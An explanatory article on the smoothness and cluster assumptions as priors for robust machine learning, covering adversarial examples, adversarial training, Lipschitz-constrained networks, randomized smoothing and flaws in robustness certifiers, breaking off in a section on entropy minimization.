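# Smoothness and cluster assumptions as priors for robust machine learning

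## What do the smoothness and cluster assumptions say, and what does robustness mean?

In machine learning, a prior is an assumption that a learning method makes before it uses any data. Many methods use one or both of two priors. The smoothness assumption is that inputs close to each other should receive similar outputs. The cluster assumption is that inputs in the same dense group share a label, so the boundary between two classes should run through regions with few data points. Both are relevant to robustness, which is roughly a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel is altered by one per cent, and a model that builds in this fact should be more robust than one that doesn't. Whether it is depends on the definitions of "close", "dense" and "change", and each word has several definitions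 that do not always agree.

### Why data are not enough

Suppose a learner has to sort inputs with ten yes-or-no features into classes A and B, and it is given the correct labels for 1,000 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. The other 24 can be labelled in 2²⁴ ways, about 16.8 million, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. Exactly half of them put any given unseen input in class A, so even with about 98 per cent of the inputs labelled, the data alone give no reason to prefer A to B. Any preference the learner has must come from elsewhere, and that preference is its prior (many textbooks call it an inductive bias).

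Smoothness is the most familiar candidate. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) defines it as the assumption that if two points are close, the corresponding outputs should be close too. Strictly speaking, this is continuity, as a footnote in the book acknowledges, but the looser name has stuck. A nearest-neighbour classifier essentially just applies this assumption, giving a new input the label of the closest training example.

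### From library documents to clusters and surfaces

The cluster assumption has older roots in document retrieval. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Automatic Classification*, stated the Cluster Hypothesis that "closely associated documents tend to be relevant to the same requests". He treated it as a claim about a particular collection, which a researcher could check. For a set of requests, the researcher computes the association between every pair of documents that are both relevant to a request, does the same for pairs in which only one document is relevant, and plots the two distributions. Grouping the documents should help retrieval if the distributions are well separated, but a clustering method has little to exploit if they overlap.

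By 2006 the idea had become a standard assumption of semi-supervised learning, where a learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. As Chapelle and colleagues state it, points in the same cluster are likely to be of the same class. A class can still span several clusters, since people write the digit 7, for example, with and without a crossbar. They also show that the assumption is equivalent to low-density separation, which requires the decision boundary to lie where data are sparse, because a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. In their example, a classifier separates handwritten zeros from ones. A digit exactly on the boundary would look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

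A modified form of smoothness links the two assumptions. It requires similar outputs for two close points only when they lie in a high-density region. Applied repeatedly along a path of closely spaced points, it implies that the inputs at either end should share a label however far apart they are, while inputs separated by a sparse gap need not. The cluster assumption therefore relates inputs that are much further apart than smoothness does, and it can be wrong over a much larger area.

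A third assumption, the manifold assumption, is that data lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the input space, and that labels vary slowly along it. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but photographs of one head as it turns differ in only a few ways. If a learning algorithm has a model of the surface, it can measure distance along it, which can change which points count as neighbours. For example, two points on adjacent turns of a spiral are close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Measuring distance along the surface also avoids a problem with high-dimensional spaces, where pairwise distances tend to become so similar that they carry little information.

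### Two labels and six unlabelled points

Suppose a line has an example of class A at 0, an example of class B at 4, and unlabelled points at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. A learner that uses only the distance to each labelled example puts the boundary halfway between them, at 2, and assigns the points at 2.5 and 3 to B.

Under the cluster assumption, the unlabelled points also affect the boundary. Neighbouring points between 0 and 3 are at most 0.5 apart, and a gap of 1 follows. The points from 0 to 3 therefore form one group, which takes the label A from its only labelled member, and the boundary goes in the middle of the gap, at 3.5. The labels are the same as before, so the boundary has moved only because of where the unlabelled points are.

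Whether 3.5 is better than 2 depends on where the true class changes, which the learner cannot check. If it changes somewhere in the gap, the boundary at 3.5 gets all eight points right, while the boundary at 2 gets two wrong and leaves the point at 2 undecided. If it changes at 2.25, the boundary at 3.5 gets the points at 2.5 and 3 wrong, and more unlabelled points along the same stretch would only reinforce the error. According to Chapelle and colleagues, unlabelled data can help only if knowing p(x), the distribution of inputs, gives information about p(y|x), the distribution of labels given an input. Otherwise, unlabelled data may make predictions worse.

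### The discovery of adversarial examples

In 2013 two groups independently showed that trained models violate plain smoothness over tiny distances, even though it looks about as safe as any assumption for images. Biggio, Corona and colleagues approached the problem from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013). Starting from a malicious PDF file, they searched within a fixed distance for the version that a detector gave the lowest "malicious" score, following the gradient (the direction in which the score changes fastest). Support vector machines (classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the training points) and neural networks were both easy to evade.

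Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. They named the altered images adversarial examples and concluded that the smoothness assumption behind many older methods does not hold for deep networks. Many of the examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data, so an accident of one training run cannot explain them.

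An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, limited in size and chosen to make the model err. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0 per cent, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51 per cent, even though the noise made the digits hardly readable. A network can be smooth in nearly every direction and still fail in the one an attacker picks, so tests with random noise reveal little about attacks.

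### A definition of robustness

Whether a perturbation is small depends on the norm (the measure of its size) and the radius (the largest size allowed). Three norms are common: the Euclidean length of the change, the largest change to any single entry, and the number of entries that change. They can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If every number changes by 8/256, or about 0.031, the largest single change is 0.031, the Euclidean length is about 1.7 and the number of changed entries is 3,072. If only one entry changes, from 0 to 1, all three measures equal 1. The second perturbation is therefore smaller by Euclidean length and by count, but 32 times larger by largest single change.

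Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier ε-robust at an input x if, for a fixed distance measure, it assigns the same label to x and to every input within distance ε of x. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the probability that the classifier labels a test input correctly and is also ε-robust there; at ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. Both conditions are needed because a classifier that labels every input A is robust at every radius but wrong on every input from another class.

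On the line, suppose that the six unlabelled points really belong to A, and that an attacker can move any point by up to 0.6. With the boundary at 3.5, the attacker can push the points at 3 and 4 across because each lies only 0.5 away, so robust accuracy is six out of eight, or 75 per cent. With the boundary at 2, only the points at 0, 0.5, 1 and 4 are both correct and safe, so robust accuracy is 50 per cent. A correct cluster assumption improves both accuracy and robustness in this case. Still, no boundary can protect both 3 and 4 at this radius, because they are 1 apart and would need to be at least 1.2 apart.

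Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, as when a hospital replaces its scanner and every image comes out slightly darker. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the change isn't chosen to hurt the model, and it may be far larger than any adversarial radius. Researchers measure its effect by the model's accuracy on the new data. In practice, adversarial attacks and distribution shift can overlap. Biggio and colleagues point out that spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, so in security work attackers also change the distribution itself.

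### Attacks from above, certificates from below

Computing robust accuracy exactly requires checking every allowed perturbation of every test input. Brau and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from the standard on-off units called ReLUs, which makes exact computation impractical for networks of interesting size. Researchers instead bound the true value from above and below.

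A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, since a better one might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer at a given input. One way to get one is to bound the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs with both a correct answer and a certificate, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For the points on the line, with the boundary at 3.5 and radius 0.6, the true robust accuracy is 75 per cent. An attack that only moves points to the left succeeds at 4 but misses the failure at 3, so it gives an estimate of 87.5 per cent. A proof technique that can guarantee only half of each point's distance to the boundary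 certifies the points from 0 to 2, or 62.5 per cent.

Papers don't always use these terms consistently. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term "robust accuracy" to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017), where it means accuracy under one particular gradient attack with a fixed step size. Many papers still use it in that sense, so the figure they report depends on how well the attack was tuned.

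It can also be badly wrong. Most attacks follow gradients. They repeatedly compute the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, take a small step that way, and return to the allowed region if the step has left it. A defence that leaves the attacker without useful gradients defeats this procedure but may leave every adversarial example in place, a problem called gradient masking. For example, suppose a classifier on the line gives class A a score of exactly 1 up to 3.1 and exactly 0 beyond. At 3 the slope is zero, which is easy to mistake for smoothness. A gradient attack has no direction to follow there, so the point looks safe, though a move of 0.2 flips the answer.

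Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, using attacks that substituted a smooth approximation where the gradient broke down or averaged over the randomness in a defence. They also listed warning signs of masked gradients, such as random search finding adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Other researchers later treated this list as a sufficient test, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that it does not catch every case.

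Evaluation has since improved. Many researchers now test defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that an attack has converged, and the variety of its attacks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 defended models, measured robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by over 10 percentage points. A fixed set of attacks still can't replace an attack designed for the specific defence. Athalye and colleagues observe that a defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one.

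### Adversarial training

One of the two defences that did not mask gradients in that survey was the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. The basic idea is older. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already trained on adversarial examples, with a fast method for generating them. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ to minimize the average loss over the training examples (x, y). Adversarial training puts a maximization inside the minimization:

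minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

In practice, each training step first runs a gradient attack to find a perturbation δ of x that makes the loss as large as it can, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss at x + δ. This in effect gives every point within ε of a training example that example's label, which imposes the smoothness assumption around the training points.

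The model kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks that Athalye and colleagues tried, which could change no pixel value by more than 0.031. Four of the masked defences fell to 0 per cent at the same limit or a similarly small one. But the method gives no guarantee, because the algorithm only approximates the inner maximum, and the loss it reduces may be lower than the true worst case. The protection is also largely specific to the norm used in training, so a model trained only against perturbations limited by their largest single change gains little against other kinds.

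With only the two labelled points on the line and ε = 0.6, adversarial training requires everything up to 0.6 to be A and everything from 3.4 to 4.6 to be B. Any boundary between 0.6 and 3.4 meets this requirement, but the boundary at 3.5 violates it. Smoothness around the labels and the cluster assumption therefore conflict here, and the data don't determine which one to relax.

### Where an assumption goes in, and what it has to get right

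A designer can encode such an assumption in the architecture, the loss, the data or an explicit prior distribution. The architecture can enforce it for every setting of the parameters, for example by using layers that cannot magnify a change in their input. In the loss, a penalty discourages violations; a standard method for clusters is entropy minimization, which favours confident predictions on unlabelled points. Because the penalty competes with the other terms of the loss, the trained model may satisfy the assumption only roughly. In the data, the designer adds altered copies of the examples with their labels unchanged. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues noted that image models were already trained on deformed pictures, but thought the practice inefficient because the deformations were so alike. An explicit prior distribution assigns a probability to each candidate function, and Chapelle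 and colleagues suggest giving more probability to functions that respect the clusters in the unlabelled data. These categories overlap, and adversarial training could count as a change to either the data or the loss.

Wherever the assumption is applied, it has to match the problem in three respects, the first of which is the measure of closeness. Van Rijsbergen gives an example in which closeness is the number of keywords two documents share. Two documents that each have only the same single keyword score 1, but so do two documents that have ten keywords each and share one. Dividing by the average number of keywords per document changes the scores to 1 and 1/10. A smoothness assumption based on the raw count would treat the second pair as being as close as the first, even though the documents in it have little in common.

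The cluster assumption depends most on the shape of the data, because it requires real gaps between the classes and enough points to show where those gaps are. However, Biggio and colleagues observe that little constrains the classifier's score where training points are scarce, and the cluster assumption puts the boundary in those sparse regions.

The assumption must also fit what the attacker can do. In the PDF problem, an attacker can add content to a file but cannot feasibly remove it, and one addition may alter several features at once. In spam filtering, the natural limit is how many words the sender can change before the message loses its meaning. A detector that is smooth under tiny changes to every feature is safe from an attack that neither the PDF attacker nor the spammer has reason to attempt, and it may have no defence against a large change to a few features.

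## How can a network be built so that its smoothness is guaranteed?

Adversarial training gives no guarantee about a new input. A designer can get a guarantee by controlling the network's Lipschitz constant. A typical network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The constant has to describe the scores, which can change gradually, rather than the label, which always jumps at the decision boundary, however slowly the input changes.

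### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Suppose the scores F have Lipschitz constant L for Euclidean distance. Then for every input x and every perturbation δ,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

The answer stays the same as long as the winning score remains above each of the others. If the perturbation changes the winning score by a and a rival's by b, the gap between them changes by a − b. For a given length of the vector (a, b), this change is largest when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions, and it is then √2 times that length. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖, and the answer cannot change while

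‖δ‖ < margin / (L√2)

For example, let L = 1 and let the top two scores be 2.0 and 1.1. The margin is 0.9, so the certified radius is 0.9/√2, or about 0.64. The smallest change in the scores that produces a tie moves both to 1.55, one down by 0.45 and the other up by 0.45. This change has length 0.64, and when L = 1 the input must change by at least that much to cause it. The calculation uses only scores the network has already computed, so the certificate takes almost no computation beyond the prediction itself. Brau and colleagues give the same result for other norms, with a different number in place of √2, such as 2 for the norm that measures a change by its largest component.

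With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.64 to one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, or a change of about 0.011 to all of them at once. Many papers use a radius of 36/255, about 0.14. Spread evenly over the picture, that changes each number by less than one of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file.

A large margin alone is weak evidence of robustness. Doubling every score doubles both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L, so the certified radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin starts at 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built with a known Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

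### Multiplying the layers

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is enough, since overestimating L only makes the certificate smaller. A network is a chain of layers, and each layer can magnify changes from the layer before. The network's constant is therefore at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero, which never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1.

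The product of the layers' largest singular values can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a largest singular value of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using the product would cut the certified radius in the example from 0.64 to 0.16. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is 4¹⁰, about a million, and the certified radius is too small to be useful. The bound is tight only when the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, and ordinary training does not ensure this.

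Orthogonal matrices remove this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, so it only rotates or reflects. All its singular values are 1, so it preserves every length, and for a chain of such matrices the product bound and the true constant are both 1. A layer with some singular values below 1 and none above 1 would also be safe, but it would shrink some differences between inputs, which may make it harder for later layers to produce a large margin.

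Activations can still shrink distances. ReLU, for example, sends both −1 and −2 to zero. Many designs replace it with an operation that sorts pairs of values or takes absolute values. Brau and colleagues describe proofs that some families of networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate every single-output function with that constant. They know of no such proof for functions with several outputs, which classifiers with many classes need.

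### Penalty, parameterization and manifold

Designers keep weight matrices orthogonal, or nearly so, in three main ways. Brau and colleagues distinguish them by whether the constraint is part of the loss, the network or the training algorithm.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use the loss. For each weight matrix W they add the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where the norm squares and adds up all the entries, and β sets the weight of the penalty against the classification loss. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, gradient descent on the penalty alone replaces each singular value s by s(1 + (1 − s²)/2). A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. But running this to the end after every weight update would cost too much, so in practice training takes only a few such steps, and the classification loss keeps pulling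 the weights away. The leftover errors multiply through the network. If each of 50 layers magnifies by 1.02, the product is about 2.7, and a certificate that assumed L = 1 would be wrong.

A parameterization makes the constraint hold whatever the training does. The learner adjusts free parameters θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed formula whose output always satisfies the constraint. The Cayley transform is one such formula. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, a matrix that changes sign when transposed, and then computes

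W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

In two dimensions, A has zeros on its diagonal, and its off-diagonal entries are a and −a for some number a. If a = 1, W is a quarter turn. Any other a gives a rotation by a different angle, so W never stretches anything.

Image networks mostly use convolutions, layers that slide a small filter across the picture, and these are harder to constrain. Cayley layers work in frequency space, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, so every layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use the matrix exponential I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is also orthogonal when Aᵀ = −A, but they have to cut the series short and recompute it for every input. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) divide each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of θᵀθ, which requires neither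 an inverse nor a series. This guarantees that no singular value exceeds 1, but some may be less than 1. All of these methods have to evaluate Φ and differentiate through it in every layer at every training step.

The third way takes Φ out of the network. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices, and an optimizer can move along it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this on a large scale. At each step it computes the ordinary gradient, removes the part that points off the surface, and multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small matrix of the same kind as A. That exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the weights stay on the surface. Large networks learn in small steps, so two to four terms of the exponential's series after I are usually accurate enough. The small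 errors still add up, so after each pass through the training data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

LipNeXt has no convolutions either. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the picture wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position, split among four directions, and mixes them back. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent, because nothing else in its blocks compares neighbouring parts of the picture. LipNeXt also avoids attention, the central layer in most language models, which multiplies parts of the input by one another and so has no finite Lipschitz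 constant.

### Training for a larger margin

A known Lipschitz constant makes the certificate valid, but the certified radius also depends on the margin. A network with L = 1 that is trained without regard to margins can classify well and still have certified radii close to zero. An ordinary network can raise its margins by scaling up its weights, but the constraint on L prevents this. The distance between inputs of different classes also limits their radii, as it did for the points at 3 and 4 on the line.

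The simplest remedy is a loss that stays positive until the margin is large enough for a chosen radius ε:

loss = max(0, L√2 · ε − margin)

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the required margin is about 0.71. An image with a margin of 0.9 adds nothing to the loss, while one with a margin of 0.3 adds 0.41 even though the network classifies it correctly.

Many current methods use a smoother version. They subtract an offset from the correct class's score, divide all the scores by a temperature t, and apply the usual cross-entropy loss, which is low when the correct class has a high probability. With two classes, a margin of 0.9 and no offset, the correct class has a probability of 0.71 at t = 1 and 0.97 at t = 0.25. The loss is already nearly zero at the lower temperature, so training concentrates on images that the network still gets wrong, whereas at the higher temperature it keeps enlarging the margin.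 As expected, Brau and colleagues report that a higher t improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, point out that dividing the scores by a temperature t during training has the same effect as multiplying the allowed Lipschitz constant L by 1/t. They therefore drop the temperature and adjust L after each pass through the data, until the network's confidence matches how often it is right. This gives a principled way to choose a point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but doesn't remove the trade-off.

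GloRo networks, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, make certification part of the classification task. They add a class that means "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus L√2 · ε. If the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.1 and L = 1, the added class scores 1.81 at ε = 0.5, which is below 2.0, so the answer is certified. At ε = 0.7 it scores 2.09, which is above 2.0, so the answer is not certified.

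The product bound can be fairly tight in networks trained like this. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, trained a GloRo network with eight hidden layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At radius 0.3, they certified 95.74 per cent of the answers on the 10,000 test images, and a set of attacks failed to change 97.46 per cent. The true share of stable answers lies between these two figures, which are 1.72 percentage points apart.

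### How much accuracy the guarantee costs

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10, using no generated training images. One of the earlier networks, BRONet (2025), is a parameterized network that builds its orthogonal matrices from reflections. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
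|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

Some of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. A LipNeXt about the size of BRONet has the same ordinary accuracy, but its certified accuracy is higher by 0.6 points at the smallest radius, rising to 3.4 at the largest. AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but its ordinary accuracy is 13 points lower than the larger LipNeXt's. With generated images added to the training data, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7 per cent ordinary accuracy and 81.7 per cent certified accuracy at 36/255.

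ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained two networks of two billion parameters each, one for a radius of 36/255 and one for a radius of 1. The first classifies 57.0 per cent of test images correctly and has 41.2 per cent certified accuracy. The second classifies 41.0 per cent correctly and has 22.4 per cent certified accuracy, so nearly half of its correct answers have no guarantee, though some of them may still be stable.

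LipNeXt's gain over earlier work depends on the radius. At radius 1, the best earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's table had 14.2 per cent certified accuracy, with 51 million parameters. At 36/255, a BRONet trained with generated images reached 40.7 per cent with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt improved on that by half a point without the extra images, but it used more than twenty times as many parameters. Size does seem to help within the LipNeXt design. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent.

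### Smoothing with random noise

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee for networks whose constant nobody knows. It wraps an existing classifier, called the base classifier, in a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee in its standard form. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise added. The noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value.
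2. For a new image x, make 100 noisy copies, classify each one, and note the most common answer, A.
3. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the share of votes that A would get from infinitely many copies, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the true share is lower.
4. If p is above one half, answer A and certify the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise give no answer.

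Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The fourth step assumes the worst about the other votes, namely that they all go to one rival. If p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes, the general formula is

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If the 0.9 is estimated from 90,000 votes out of 100,000, allowing for sampling error reduces the radius only to about 0.63.

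The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier that assigns 90 per cent of the noisy copies to A. Perturbing the image moves the whole cloud of copies in one direction, and the vote for A falls fastest if A's region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. For 90 per cent of the cloud to be on the A side, the boundary must be 1.28σ = 0.64 from the centre. Moving the image by 0.64 puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary, where A has exactly half the votes. Any smaller move leaves A with a majority, and no other base classifier with the same vote share does worse. No method can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the base classifier might be this worst case.

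The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can have any architecture or size. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the base classifier can remain easy to attack. The noise makes the vote a new classifier that averages over a large region, and a small perturbation barely changes that region. Without the vote, accuracy under random noise is weak evidence of how a network responds to an attack. The base classifier still has to be accurate on very noisy images, so the first step trains it on them.

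Brau and colleagues show that randomized smoothing amounts to a Lipschitz constraint. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each class's share of the vote gives a score whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is, so the gap between two scores has a constant of at most 2/σ. In the example, the scores are 1.28 and −1.28, and dividing their gap of 2.56 by the constant of 4 gives 0.64 again. Randomized smoothing gets this smoothness by averaging instead of building it into the weights as orthogonal layers do.

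The noise level σ controls the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and ordinary accuracy was 67 per cent. With σ = 0.5, they certified 37 per cent at radius 1, and ordinary accuracy fell to 57 per cent. With σ = 1, they certified 12 per cent at radius 3, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44 per cent.

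These old results are well ahead of LipNeXt's at radius 1, with 37 per cent certified accuracy against 22.4 and 57 per cent ordinary accuracy against 41.0. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images, but a sampling error of a couple of percentage points can't explain gaps of about 15. Smoothing has also improved since, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, partly because newer versions clean each copy before classifying it, using a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise). So for large Euclidean perturbations of ImageNet pictures, networks with a guarantee built into their weights are still considerably less accurate than classifiers that get their guarantee by voting.

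### Time and certainty

The vote is slow, however. On a single graphics card, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for one ImageNet picture. At that speed, the 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set would take about two months. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per picture, but it gave no answer 12 per cent of the time. That fell to 1 per cent with 10,000 copies.

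A Lipschitz network produces its answer and the certificate in one pass. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, compared its speed with that of randomized smoothing on a related task, labeling every pixel of a street scene. Their Lipschitz networks were about 600 times faster, with comparable certificates, and certified images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds. That speed probably makes them the better choice for a driving system that has to react in real time.

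A Lipschitz certificate is certain if the bound on L is correct and the arithmetic is exact, whereas a smoothing certificate may be false with a probability that the user chooses, usually 0.1 per cent for each image. Hu and colleagues consider even this too high for security-critical uses. Lowering the probability requires more copies or a smaller radius. The number of copies also limits the radius, even when every copy votes for the same class. With 100,000 copies in full agreement, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, because a very small share of the copies that were not sampled might vote differently.

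An attacker can also exploit the system's option to give no answer. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie. The true majority is still the same, as guaranteed, but a finite sample may be too close to call, and the system then often declines to answer.

### Stable but wrong

Both kinds of certificate prove that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network reads a handwritten 7 as a 1 with L = 1 and a margin of 0.9, the formula certifies the 1 out to a radius of 0.64, just as it would a correct answer. Researchers can leave wrong answers out of certified accuracy because they know the labels of the test images. A system in use can still attach a radius to each answer, but it has no labels to check the answers against.

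### When the certificate itself is wrong

A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that computes it. Tobler and colleagues found that the published certifier for GloRo networks could certify answers that a small change to the input can alter.

Tobler and colleagues started with an ordinary digit classifier that had an accuracy of 98.45 per cent and no special robustness. They repeatedly halved all the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled all those in its last. The two changes cancel, so the network gives the same answers and its Lipschitz constant is essentially unchanged. But a bug made the certifier compute far too small a constant for layers with very small weights, and dividing by that constant gave enormous radii. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at radius 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of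 the certified test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13 per cent. Someone could publish a network like this, and anyone who checked it with the standard tool would believe it was robust.

They found two more faults. The certifier accepted, at any radius, any answer whose scores were all equal, although the margin is then zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such scores. Rounding errors could also make the computed constant exactly zero when the weights were tiny.

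Fixing these faults would still leave a weakness in the method. GloRo's certifier estimates each layer's largest singular value by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. Each estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches the current vector, so it can't exceed the true maximum but can fall below it. For example, if a matrix multiplies one coordinate by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, and the starting vector is (1, 1), the first estimate is 2.24 and the second is 2.98. Stopping at the first would make the certified radius 34 per cent too large.

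Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further roots to undo the repeated squaring. For the same matrix, the successive estimates are 3.16, 3.01 and 3.0001. Stopping early therefore gives a radius that is too small, which is safe.

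The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for checking mathematical proofs about code, and uses exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. On small networks, it certifies almost as many answers as the unverified program. The difference was only 0.02 percentage points on the digit classifier trained with GloRo's method. So far, the certifier handles only simple ReLU networks without convolutions. The CIFAR-10 network had 57.7 per cent ordinary accuracy and 35.95 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141. That certified accuracy is about half of what LipNeXt reaches at essentially the same radius, and computing tight bounds for the network took hours. Some rounding problems also remain outside the verified part of the program.

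LipNeXt's figures have not been checked in a comparable way. Hu and colleagues trained it with 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three significant digits, to save time and memory. As Brau and colleagues observe, whether its Lipschitz constant is really 1 then depends on the arithmetic of the whole computation, which a proof about real numbers does not cover.

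## How is the cluster assumption turned into a training rule?

The cluster assumption depends on where the data lie, whereas a Lipschitz constraint applies everywhere in the input space. A designer therefore can't fully build the cluster assumption into the architecture in advance. Most methods instead add it to the loss as a penalty computed on unlabelled inputs.

### Entropy minimization

In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed a penalty on unconfident predictions. If a classifier gives an input the class probabilities f₁, …, f_K, the entropy of that prediction is

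H(f) = −Σ f_k log f_k

The prediction (0.5, 0.5) has entropy 0.69, the maximum for two classes, while (0.9, 0.1) has entropy 0.33. Training minimizes

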